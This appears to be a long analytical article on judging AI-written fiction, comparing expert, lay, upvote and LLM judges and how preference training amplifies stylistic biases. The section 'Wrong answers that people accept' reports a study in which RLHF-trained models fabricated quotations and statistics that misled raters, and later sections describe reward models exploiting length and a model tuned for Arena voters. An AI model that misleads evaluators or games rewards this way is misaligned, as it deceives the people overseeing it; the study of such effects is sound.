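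Two of the pairs show why it's hard to generalise about ornate prose. In one, a robot says, "I'm sorry", and the narrator adds, "as if apology were the door you walk through after a law". All seven readers chose that story, and one called the line deeply philosophical. In the other pair, GPT-5 wrote a story narrated by a house, in which silence "widened its jaw" and memories keep texture instead of time, while GPT-4o wrote a more conventional story about a girl grieving for her brother. Five of the seven readers preferred GPT-4o's story, and all seven found it more empathetic.

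### Carelessness or different tastes?

Low agreement could mean that readers weren't paying attention or that they liked different things. In the instructions-only condition of the MFA experiment, experts agreed more about writing quality (kappa = 0.41) than lay readers did (kappa = 0.08). Both groups judged the same pairs, so closely matched texts can't explain the difference.

Careless clicking could, in principle, explain the lay readers' low agreement. If 44% of them were careful and agreed with one another as much as the experts did (0.41), while the other 56% clicked at random, two lay readers picked at random would both be careful about 19% of the time. Agreement among all the lay readers would then be 19% of 0.41, or about 0.08, which matches the reported figure.

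But random clicking can't explain the lay readers' overall preferences. After fine-tuning, they chose the AI passage as better written 70% of the time. If 56% of them had clicked at random, the careful ones would have had to choose AI about 95% of the time to produce that result:

(0.56 × 50%) + (0.44 × 95%) ≈ 70%

The experts chose it 58% of the time, so even then the careful lay readers wouldn't have shared the experts' taste. Most of the lay readers were probably responding to something in the passages.

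The lay readers weren't all taking the same shortcut, because kappa would have been high if they had all picked the passage with the smoother opening. The figures fit better with a weak shared preference for easier prose, mixed with personal taste and some inattention.

Kappa can also hide a preference that all readers share. If every reader had a 70% chance of choosing the AI passage in each pair, two readers would agree 58% of the time, but kappa would be zero when choices are recorded as "human" or "AI". This is because kappa counts the agreement expected from a shared preference as chance, and rises above zero only when readers also agree on which pairs are exceptions. After fine-tuning, the experts' kappa rose to 0.67, even though their votes split 58 to 42. They usually agreed that the AI passage was better in some pairs and the human passage in others, so the split didn't mean they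 were indifferent.

The seven undergraduates provide more direct evidence that taste varies. One chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of the pairs and another in 36.7%. Random choices would almost never reach 80% over 60 pairs, so at least the first reader had a steady preference, and the second clearly didn't share it. The researchers also found that each reader's answers about particular qualities matched their overall choices. This is weaker evidence, because a reader who picked a favourite on a whim and then favoured it on every quality would look just as consistent.

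A retest like the three-day one with ChatGPT answers would be more informative, because readers with settled tastes would repeat their own choices even when they disagreed with each other.

### Whose judgement should count?

If quality is something in a text that people can learn to see, there is a good case for using expert judgement as the standard. When both groups judged the same pairs, experts agreed with one another far more than lay readers did and could point to the lines that persuaded them. Experts also switched their preference when the AI prose changed, which is hard to explain as simple loyalty to human writers. Someone who has read thousands of student stories can recognise a stale image that a newcomer finds fresh. Researchers who want to know what is wrong with a story should probably ask an expert, and some benchmarks rely on professional writers for this reason.

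People trained together may agree because they learned the same taste. The 28 writers were aged 25 to 35, and most came from a few American programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon note that such programmes once taught students to "show, don't tell" and later to "find your voice", so what counts as good writing has changed within living memory. If romance editors, Nigerian novelists and Spanish critics independently chose the same passages, the case for a real standard would be much stronger.

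One argument for trusting ordinary readers is that fiction exists for the people who read it. If someone enjoys a clear poem about sadness more than a satire on a defunct newspaper, an expert has no obvious authority to call that enjoyment mistaken. Lay preference is also the right evidence for some questions. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI books could take sales from human authors, and most book buyers don't have an MFA. They cite a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54% preferred the AI text. With that many people, chance differences between readers hardly matter. The choice of passages matters much more, and people who take a newspaper's quiz about AI aren't a random sample of the public.

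Even if the audience should decide, votes on short extracts may be a poor way to consult it. People normally choose their own books, spend hours with them and know who wrote them. Knowing the author could affect their ratings considerably. In Porter and Machery's study, telling people that AI had written a poem lowered its rating by 0.81 points, nearly four-fifths of the AI poems' 1.05-point lead. Readers of a 450-word extract also can't judge whether a novel's plot holds together or whether its style becomes tiresome over several chapters.

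Marco and colleagues argue that good writing depends on the reader, and that researchers lose information when they average out disagreements. This view makes sense of the MFA experiment without assuming that either group is wrong. It's also practical, since a thriller publisher needs to know what thriller readers like and can ignore a poetry editor who finds the prose plain. The view doesn't depend on whether the two profiles the researchers claim to have found are real.

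This last position fits the evidence best, but it works only for groups that share a standard. Lay readers barely share one (their kappa was 0.08), so their average verdict may match almost nobody's taste. Fans of a genre, like the crime and thriller readers studied by Chung and colleagues, may be a more useful group to study.

Even if a story's quality depends on the reader, readers can still be wrong about what happens in it, such as whether the bear in a bedtime story gets home. The right judges of quality depend on what the story is for. Parents and children should decide whether a bedtime story works at bedtime, although a children's editor might be better at explaining why one doesn't.

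## Attempts to measure writing quality directly

Several groups have tried to measure how good writing is, rather than how many people like it, but they have no answer key. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon. Anyone can check that it is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, but a dull poem would pass all three checks. The qualities that make a poem good are harder to list, and they can conflict, since a more surprising image may also be less clear.

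The right style also depends on the occasion. In one comparison published with Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, a 2026 writing leaderboard, a parent planned to bring coffee to school staff and say a few words of thanks for the gift cards they had given the family while a child was in hospital. In Kimi K2's version of the speech, the parent hoped the steam would fog up the teachers' glasses "the way your compassion blurred our fear". A professional writer preferred a plainer speech by GPT-5.2 Chat, and thought such metaphors might suit an awards ceremony but were awkward here.

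That verdict is partly a matter of taste, especially as the parent had asked for emotion. But Kimi's speech also mentions intensive care, $25 gift cards and fading scars, none of which were in the parent's request. Unless these guesses were right, the parent would have had to cut them before reading the speech aloud. A single score for writing quality combines faults of taste with made-up details like these.

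### Professional writers and an LLM judge

The judges for Hemingway-bench came from Surge's own platform and included screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons of responses to requests as varied as emails to landlords and 1950s Beat poetry. They gave each response an overall score and assessed eight qualities: creativity, writing quality, coherence, truthfulness, verbosity, humour, instruction following and "implicit intent" (what the user wanted but didn't spell out).

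EQ-Bench, a website of AI benchmarks, uses an LLM judge instead. According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, producing 96 pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores every piece against a rubric and then compares pairs of pieces by different models. The rating formula gives more credit for a clear win than for a narrow one.

Surge ran EQ-Bench's judge on some of its own comparisons. In one, a fan of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown asked for a short story in her style about moving from high school to college. Kimi K2's story is about 890 words long. In its opening lines, time moves "like a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past", and the narrator's mother wrings a dish towel "like it owed her money". Gemini 3 Flash's story is about 500 words long and begins with a car full of "towels and advice I didn't ask for".

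Surge's human judges unanimously preferred Gemini's story. One counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of Kimi's story and called the effect "excessive to the point of parody". The same judge complained that it ends years after college, when the request was for a story about getting there.

The LLM judge chose Kimi's story, favouring it on seven of nine criteria. The judge marks the strength of each preference with up to five plus signs, and Kimi received 28 in total. Gemini received three across the other two criteria, avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload". The judge therefore penalised Kimi's excess of metaphor, but the same vivid phrases could have raised Kimi's marks for originality, atmosphere, character and writing quality. Even a maximum score for avoiding poetic overload would have left Gemini behind by 28 to 6.

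The human verdict is also debatable. The first eight sentences of Gemini's story contain about four figurative images, including a graduation that "felt like a polite eviction", so it isn't plain. These images are quick jokes with an obvious point, whereas it's hard to say what the hound's tail is doing in the past. The stories seem to differ more in how well their images work than in how many they use. Only about a sixth of Kimi's story takes place after the narrator's first months at college. The judge also conceded that Kimi had caught Brown's Southern voice and feminism fairly well, which might matter a lot to someone who loves her books.

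Another of Surge's examples is less fair to EQ-Bench, because the task was a text message and the judging criteria were written for fiction. A woman wanted a text telling her partner that she was leaving him. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro wrote a long letter with headings such as "Incompetence and Lack of Initiative", and promised him time with the children although she was leaving them with him. EQ-Bench's judge wrongly preferred the letter, partly for its organisation and its "world and atmosphere".

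### What 43% agreement would mean

Surge reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". For a choice between two texts, chance agreement would be 50%. The phrase "as little as" suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results, but Surge gives neither the others nor the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 53%, so the result would be consistent with chance. With 1,000, it would run from 40% to 46%, which would mean that the scoring tended to favour the text the writers liked less. It would also help to know how often the writers agreed with one another, because no scoring method can match all of them when they disagree.

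The two leaderboards rank Kimi K2 very differently. It was second on EQ-Bench when Surge wrote its criticism, but 33rd of 35 models on Hemingway-bench by August 2026, 168 points behind Gemini 3 Flash. If Surge uses the usual rating scale, its writers would prefer Gemini's text about 72% of the time and Kimi's the rest, so a single published example is weak evidence of how the two models usually compare.

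EQ-Bench's developers, quoted in Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, warn that they don't correct for the judge's possible bias toward its own writing, that the judge marks erotica down severely, and that it probably has other biases of style and content.

EQ-Bench has also tested LLM judges, though the test doesn't answer Surge's criticism. *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* (2024) describes a version in which each judge scored creative writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. One measure of success was how well the scores matched the models' Arena ratings. That can show whether a judge tells strong models from weak ones, but if Arena voters reward text that merely looks impressive, a judge with the same weakness would also have passed.

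### Do Arena voters read for two seconds?

In its main attack on LMArena, "LMArena is a cancer on AI", Surge AI claims that voters skim for two seconds and then click on their favourite. At an average reading speed, two seconds is enough for about eight words. Plushcap, which tracks company blogs, dates the post to 1 December 2025.

Surge publishes no timings to support this. Its evidence is a review of 500 votes, in which it disagreed with 52%, and two examples. In one, voters were offered conflicting answers about cake pans, and the winner claimed that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The areas are easy to check:

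round pan: π × 4.5² ≈ 64 square inches

rectangular pan: 9 × 13 = 117 square inches

In one example, the winning answer was wrong by a wide margin, so a difference in taste can't justify the vote. In the other, the winning answer misplaced a line of dialogue in *The Wizard of Oz*. These examples show that voters sometimes prefer answers with errors, but they don't show how long voters spent reading. Someone could read both answers about the film slowly and still need to watch it to know which was right.

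If the 52% is representative, Arena's votes matched Surge's judgement no better than chance, far below the 72% to 83% agreement between experts and voters in Arena's own 2024 study. Changes in the models and requests since then may explain some of the difference. Surge's method could explain more. Surge doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, whether its reviewers knew which answer had won, or whether it counted a reviewer's tie as disagreement with a voter who picked a side.

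The association between varied vocabulary and winning on the French arena suggests that many voters read at least a few sentences, though some surely skim. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a forum thread jumploops started about Surge's post, one Arena voter described asking only about niche subjects they knew well, so that mistakes would be easy to spot. Another user replied that there was no reason to think this voter was typical.

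Surge AI and Arena both have money at stake. Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among Surge's customers for data and evaluation. Surge AI repeated its accusation in 2026 while launching Antidote, a rival leaderboard on which experts judge answers in their own fields. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that Arena's revenue from paid evaluation was running at $100 million a year in June 2026.

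Arena doesn't seem to have answered Surge directly. Brapodd's notes on a podcast interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describe users as "surprisingly good judges" of models, but call separating style from substance an unsolved problem. LMArena was similarly cautious in 2024, when it introduced style control and called it "just a first step". Latent Space's notes on its own interview with Angelopoulos emphasise that the scores reflect millions of real votes and that a quarter of users work in software.

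None of this shows how long people read, and collecting more votes does not remove a bias that most voters share. Arena could do much to settle the question by publishing how much time passes between the two answers appearing and the vote.

### Learning from an editor's changes

Two stories in a vote usually differ in many ways, whereas an edited paragraph keeps most of the content and changes what the editor disliked. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, used such edits to train reward models for writing quality. (Tuhin Chakrabarty also led the experiment with MFA writers.)

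One study used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, each scored from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one paragraph, a narrator waits in a car during a storm. The editor made many small changes, including cutting a description of the rain "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart", and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. The best reward model was trained on 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs, both to pick the edited version and to predict the scores.

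To test it, the researchers combined five existing collections into the Writing Quality Benchmark. The table shows how often the edit-trained model and GPT-4o, used as a judge without examples, chose the "right" text in each collection.

| Texts compared | What decides the right answer | Different pairs | Edit-trained model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published author's paragraph and an AI version | Assumption that the author's is better | 560 | 99.8% | 7.5% |
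| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Majority of three experts | 72 | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | Majority of three professional writers | 603 | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Well-known author's passage and a student's imitation | Assumption that the author's is better | 150 | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| Two AI answers from Arena | One voter's choice | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.4% |

Experts compared the texts in only 675 of these 3,344 pairs. For another 710, nobody compared the texts, and the ground truth is the author's reputation. That is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph by Alice Munro, but it could be wrong. The paper's headline accuracy of 74.3% is the average of the five percentages, so a set of 72 pairs counts as much as a set of 1,959. If every pair counted equally, accuracy would be about 64%.

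GPT-4o preferred the AI version to the published author's paragraph in 92.5% of comparisons. It had written some of the AI versions, so it may have been favouring its own style. A later model, o3, preferred the author's paragraph in 67.7% of these comparisons and scored 64.3% on the whole benchmark. Newer models have since replaced both.

The AI detector Pangram scored 100% on the same pairs, so the edit-trained model may have achieved its near-perfect score simply by recognising AI writing and marking it down. But the model must have learned something more, because it beat Pangram by 16 points on the edited paragraphs and by 20 on the students' imitations, where both texts were by people.

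The edit-trained model did no better than chance at predicting the Arena votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that those votes may be noisy. But the votes can't be pure noise, because o3 predicted 59.6% of the 1,959 correctly, which would almost never happen by chance. Arena voters were responding to something that the editors' changes don't capture, which could be usefulness, a surface feature or a different taste in stories.

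Nine professional writers then checked the reward model's judgement on new texts. For each of 100 AI drafts, another AI system produced 20 edited versions, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The writers ranked that version, the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. They agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

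The nine writers came from leading MFA programmes and had similar backgrounds to the editors who supplied the training data. The test therefore shows that the model can predict this group's taste, which other experienced readers may not share. Editors often cut words, so the model may also have learned to use brevity as a shortcut. In the paper's full example, the draft has about 275 words and scores 3.30, while the two edits have about 245 and 175 words and score 4.43 and 6.84. This is weak evidence because it is only one example, but the researchers don't report how well brevity alone would have predicted the writers' rankings.

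In a further analysis, the researchers retrained the model on extra paragraphs, giving every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every one by a published MFA student a 7.5. The new model gave well-known authors a median of 8.9 and language models working from short prompts medians of 4.8 to 6.6. It generalized to authors who weren't in its training data, but the result is partly circular because the training scores already gave award-winning authors top marks.

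### Learning from upvotes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, EACL 2026) relies on the judgements of ordinary readers. It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a shared prompt and readers upvote what they like. For two stories on the same prompt, *LitBench* treats the one with more upvotes as better.

Upvotes also depend on timing and luck, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and the gap had to be at least 25%. The more popular story also had to be the later one, so that extra time to collect votes couldn't explain its lead. In the remaining pairs, the longer story had more upvotes 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories led equally often. A reward model trained without this last step chose the longer story in most cases.

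LitBench kept 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Its best reward models predicted the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same model is behind the EQ-Bench judge that agreed with Surge's writers as little as 43% of the time. The two comparisons used different instructions and different readers, but LitBench's stories were also written by people, who seldom pack in metaphors as Kimi K2 does. An LLM judge may be reasonably accurate on ordinary fiction and still overrate a style that other language models produce in bulk.

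Asking a reward model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. Off-the-shelf judges were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot. This correlation is weak evidence in favour of judges that consider more than the wording.

The upvotes reflect the tastes of one community. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a joke. One winning entry, exactly 50 words long, describes a singer who bows to thunderous applause, then opens the "microphone" and pours out shampoo. An automated analysis linked winning to characters' inner thoughts and witty dialogue, and losing to long explanations of an invented world. A good punchline takes skill, but a benchmark that rewards punchlines could undervalue quieter stories.

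Reddit users could upvote a story after reading all of it or just a funny first line, and they didn't have to read the other story in the pair or compare the two. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, social dynamics and an author's reputation can all affect upvotes.

Their test on AI stories gave a much weaker result. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the stories that the reward model had ranked best and worst. The crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best only 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 should be easier to tell apart than two typical stories. Perhaps the stories were all similar, or perhaps the crowdworkers' preferences differed from those of Reddit users.

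Fein and colleagues also tested their best reward model on the Writing Quality Benchmark. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of the five parts, close to guessing. On the fifth, which compares well-known authors with student imitators, it scored 66.8%, almost the same as the edit-trained model's 67.3%. Upvotes and professional edits seem to teach models similar things about human prose, but there is very little overlap in what they teach about AI prose.

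### How the four benchmarks compare

| | Hemingway-bench | EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Writing Quality Benchmark | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of judgements | Professional writers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Experts, Arena voters and authors' reputations | Reddit upvotes |
| Reading time | "Hours, not seconds", but no timings | Processes the whole text | Not reported | Unknown |
| Agreement between judges | Not reported | A single judge | Majority votes in two of five parts | Not measured |
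| What outsiders can check | Ratings and six full comparisons | The judge, by running it on other texts | Data and models | Data and code |
| Surface features that might still earn points | Restraint | Metaphors, elaborate structure | Brevity, not sounding like AI | Twists, jokes |

None of the projects that rely on people publishes reading times, including the one that promotes itself mainly on slow reading. The two Rita Mae Brown stories take just over five minutes to read once, so a typical comparison of that length wouldn't take "hours" unless the judges reread and checked a great deal. Surge's writers may well be careful, as their detailed comments suggest, but similar comments from Arena's voters would have to count as evidence of care too.

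Outsiders can check the research benchmarks more easily, because they can download the data and repeat the analysis, though LitBench's test set consists of links to Reddit comments and may shrink as authors delete their stories. Surge could criticise EQ-Bench in such detail because it could run the judge itself, which outsiders can't do with Surge's writers. Arena falls between the two, because LMArena shares only part of its voting data but has released 140,000 conversations that others can inspect (LMArena, 2025).

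Hemingway-bench also separates its top models less clearly than its numbered ranks suggest. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was well ahead, but the second-place model's uncertainty range overlapped with those of the models tied for twelfth. More comparisons would narrow the ranges but would not show whether different professionals would rank the models in the same order.

Expert readers can develop shortcuts too. They may count metaphors because it is quick, or start to treat plainness as a sign of quality after seeing too much overwritten AI prose. Careful readers also make mistakes. When comparing two stories about a neighbour's missing cat, one of Surge's judges complained that the characters in the losing story never grow. But its cat-hating hero ends up checking his own hallway, half hoping to see the cat.

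Surge's judges don't always choose the plainer text, though. One request was for a comic horror story about someone whose whole life turns out to be a set-up by the British illusionist Derren Brown. The winner, by Kimi K2.5, has milk that "expired yesterday but tasted like tomorrow" and ends with "The milk tastes like applause." It beat a story by Nova 2 Pro that was much easier to follow. The judge wrote that Kimi's story made no sense at first, but that "the mental fog began to clear" in the third paragraph. A voter who stopped reading before then might well have chosen Nova's, so reading to the end can also help the stranger and more ornate story.

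## What models learn from these judgements

If raters slightly prefer ornate stories, preference training can produce a model whose stories are almost all ornate. This is because a small gap in the reward model's scores can greatly change what the language model writes.

### How a slight preference grows

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model writes an ornate bear story 20% of the time and a plain one 80% of the time. The stories are otherwise equally good, and raters choose the ornate one in 55% of pairs. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula learns to score the ornate story higher by:

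ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

If training finds the best possible trade-off between a high score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result is:

new odds of ornate = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ penalty strength)

The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25.

| Penalty strength | Odds multiplied by | Share of ornate stories after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

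In the last row, plain stories won 45% of the votes but make up only 7% of what the model writes. Even if the raters' taste for ornament was legitimate, this is a poor result, because nearly half of their votes went to plain stories.

Real training is messier. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which traces how a shift in raters' choices could pass into a model, notes that the size of the change depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how scores vary across possible answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference training that Ouyang and colleagues used.)

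*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that this stage of training can amplify a bias but can't create one, so the source must be the learned reward. This is consistent with the formula above, where a score gap of zero leaves the odds unchanged. But the learned reward can favour ornament even if raters don't, when the better stories in the training data also happen to be ornate.

A reward model can also overvalue features that a writer can add repeatedly. Suppose it adds 0.20 for every striking image, but was trained only on stories with one, two or three. It would then score a story with ten images 2.0 points above one with none, which implies that raters would choose the ten-image story 88% of the time. No rater has read such a story, and many might hate it. This is one way that a mild liking for "eyeball kicks" could produce a page full of them, though nobody has shown that it did.

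### Longer answers from NVIDIA's reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, lists verbosity among the biases that can be amplified. Wang and colleagues measured a large increase in response length when they used their HelpSteer3-Preference data to train Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model.

They built one reward model from choices between English-language answers to general, scientific and coding requests, and another from choices between answers in 13 other languages. The preferred answers were on average 8.7% to 19.4% longer than the rejected ones in the English data, depending on the subject, but only 3.6% longer in the multilingual data. They then trained one copy of Llama with each of these reward models, and a third copy with an older one. The table shows averages for answers to WildBench, a set of 1,024 varied requests. An LLM judge gave the scores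 for creative tasks.

| Reward model used | Characters per answer | Headings | Bold markers | List items | Creative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3,790 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| English | 13,133 | 9.7 | 25.3 | 29.0 | 65.0 |
| Multilingual | 3,607 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 58.7 |
| Older | 4,154 | 1.7 | 14.1 | 18.3 | 63.6 |

With the English reward model, answers became about three and a half times as long. Assuming roughly six characters a word, the average reading time rose from under three minutes to about nine. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model exploited the raters' preference for longer answers and produced answers far longer than those the reward model had been trained on.

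The extra length seems to have raised scores only slightly. The copy trained with the older reward model gained 8.1 points on creative tasks while its answers grew by less than a tenth. The copy with the longest answers gained 9.5 points, and even that 1.4-point difference may reflect the LLM judge's bias toward longer answers.

In a separate test, the English reward model sometimes scored a longer wrong answer above a right one. Each pair contained one right answer and one with a deliberate error. When both were concise, the model scored the right answer higher 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was wordier, and to 54.9% when it also had headings, bold text and lists. The multilingual reward model's rate fell only from 84.7% to 76.7%. Scoring the wrong answer higher is a measurement error, because each pair has a known right answer.

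The raters may not have been at fault. NVIDIA told raters judging code to check that it had enough comments, so a better answer would often be longer. The difference in length between preferred and rejected answers was largest for coding, at 19.4%. Raters can follow the instructions perfectly and still produce data from which a reward model learns that longer answers are better.

Wang and colleagues advise people collecting preference data to check how features such as headings differ between preferred and rejected answers, because those differences will greatly influence the trained model. The advice is sensible, but average differences don't reliably predict how the model will change. In the multilingual data, preferred answers had 76.5% more bold markers than rejected ones, a wider gap than in any of the English subjects, yet the model trained on those choices used no more bold than before.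 The run with the English reward model also lasted 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual one, although it made smaller adjustments at each step. Some of the difference in answer length may therefore come from longer training.

Wang and colleagues also defend the long answers. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text, the wordy model added a guide to the notation, an explanation of the tune, a list of software and tips on composing. The researchers suggest that beginners would find this useful and that other people can skip it. But the additions contain mistakes, which beginners are the least likely to notice. For example, the model set the basic note length to an eighth note and then described "A4" as a whole note, when four eighths make a half note.

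### Wrong answers that people accept

Preference training may also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with reading comprehension and programming, using small models that are now obsolete. They studied correctness, so their results aren't direct evidence about prose.

In the reading task, QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, APPS, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

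The table shows how often people accepted an incorrect answer as correct. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | People's judgements of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY | Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

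The paper's summary reports the rises as 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more wrong answers on each task. The models hardly became more accurate.

Raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. On QuALITY they used their full three minutes both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model was better at inventing evidence. In one argument about academic publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported the answer.

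The models can learn this even from raters who aren't hurried. The people whose judgements trained the first QuALITY reward model had no time limit, and the result was almost the same as with Arena votes. The people in the final test were hurried and couldn't have read the whole passage.

A later critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, gives another reason why the two reward models produced similar results. It reports what they consider major bugs in the code. Both QuALITY reward models received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also cut the language model's passages to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the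 question.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with full passages, a newer Llama model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but doesn't fully explain why accuracy originally fell as reward rose.

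The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics point out that those judges had other help and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They also found that the limit cut off the ends of about a third of the programming problems, but didn't rerun that task.

The critique is persuasive about ordinary training, where a developer would normally give the models the whole text. But people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique doesn't invalidate that result. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and nobody else seems to have repeated it with the bugs fixed. The critics still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The disputed experiment is perhaps best understood as an extreme case, in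 which the judge providing the reward had not seen the source.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much tuning for voters can change a model's rank. In launch text quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta released a different version for download.

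Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and adding the public version to the site, where it ranked 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the published comparisons showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

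Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised entries and that the model's name on Arena included the word "Experimental". A Meta vice-president also denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks, but that is a separate accusation from tuning a model for voters.

Emoticons can't explain all of the fall from second to 32nd, because the experimental version may also have given more helpful answers. Its rank dropped when Arena held tone, length and formatting constant, but those tests didn't show what else Meta had changed. The episode shows that an arena rank can depend heavily on the final tuning, so one version's rank is a poor guide to another's.

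Arena has since tightened its rules. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* let companies test unreleased models anonymously, but didn't require them to confirm that they would release the same model they tested. By April 2026, Arena required written confirmation of this before it would list a model's score ahead of release, and promised to remove any model that turned out to differ. The older policy also let a company choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the voter doesn't see) for a public model, and such a prompt could ask for a warmer tone. Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* omits this permission, though the omission isn't a ban.

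Under the new rules, a company can't advertise one model's score and release a different model, but it can still tune a model for Arena voters and release that model to everyone. If voters reward surface features, the public would get a model tuned to produce them.

### Picking the variant that voters like

A company can also adapt to voters without further training by testing several versions and releasing the favourite. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the weeks before the Llama 4 launch.

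The best score among many versions is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in both cases, so neither gap is firm evidence of a real difference.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. Arena calculated that choosing among 50 versions would inflate a rating by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the inflation would disappear as new votes arrived.

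New votes remove luck from the ratings, but they don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. Suppose, for illustration, that 27 versions are equally accurate but differ in style, and that their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The most popular version would typically be about 20 points above the average, and it would stay there however many votes came in. Arena considers it good that companies can identify their best models this way. Whether it is good depends on how closely voters' preferences match the models' quality.

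Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a small model from Cohere, an AI company where several of them worked and whose models compete on Arena, each with a different share of Arena data. With no Arena data, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

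Arena replied, fairly, that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment can't show that the model would rank higher on the real leaderboard. Practice on Arena requests could also have made the model better at answering them, so the gain may not be due to style. MMLU can't settle the question, because a model can write better answers without learning new facts.

### Human votes or automatic rewards?

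These cases are often cited together as evidence of what human raters teach models, but people supplied the reward in only some of them.

| Case | What guided the training | How researchers measured the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, English reward model | Human choices | Counts of characters and formatting |
| Wen and colleagues, QuALITY | Human judgements or votes | People with three minutes |
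| Wen and colleagues, APPS | Two automatic tests | People with ten minutes |
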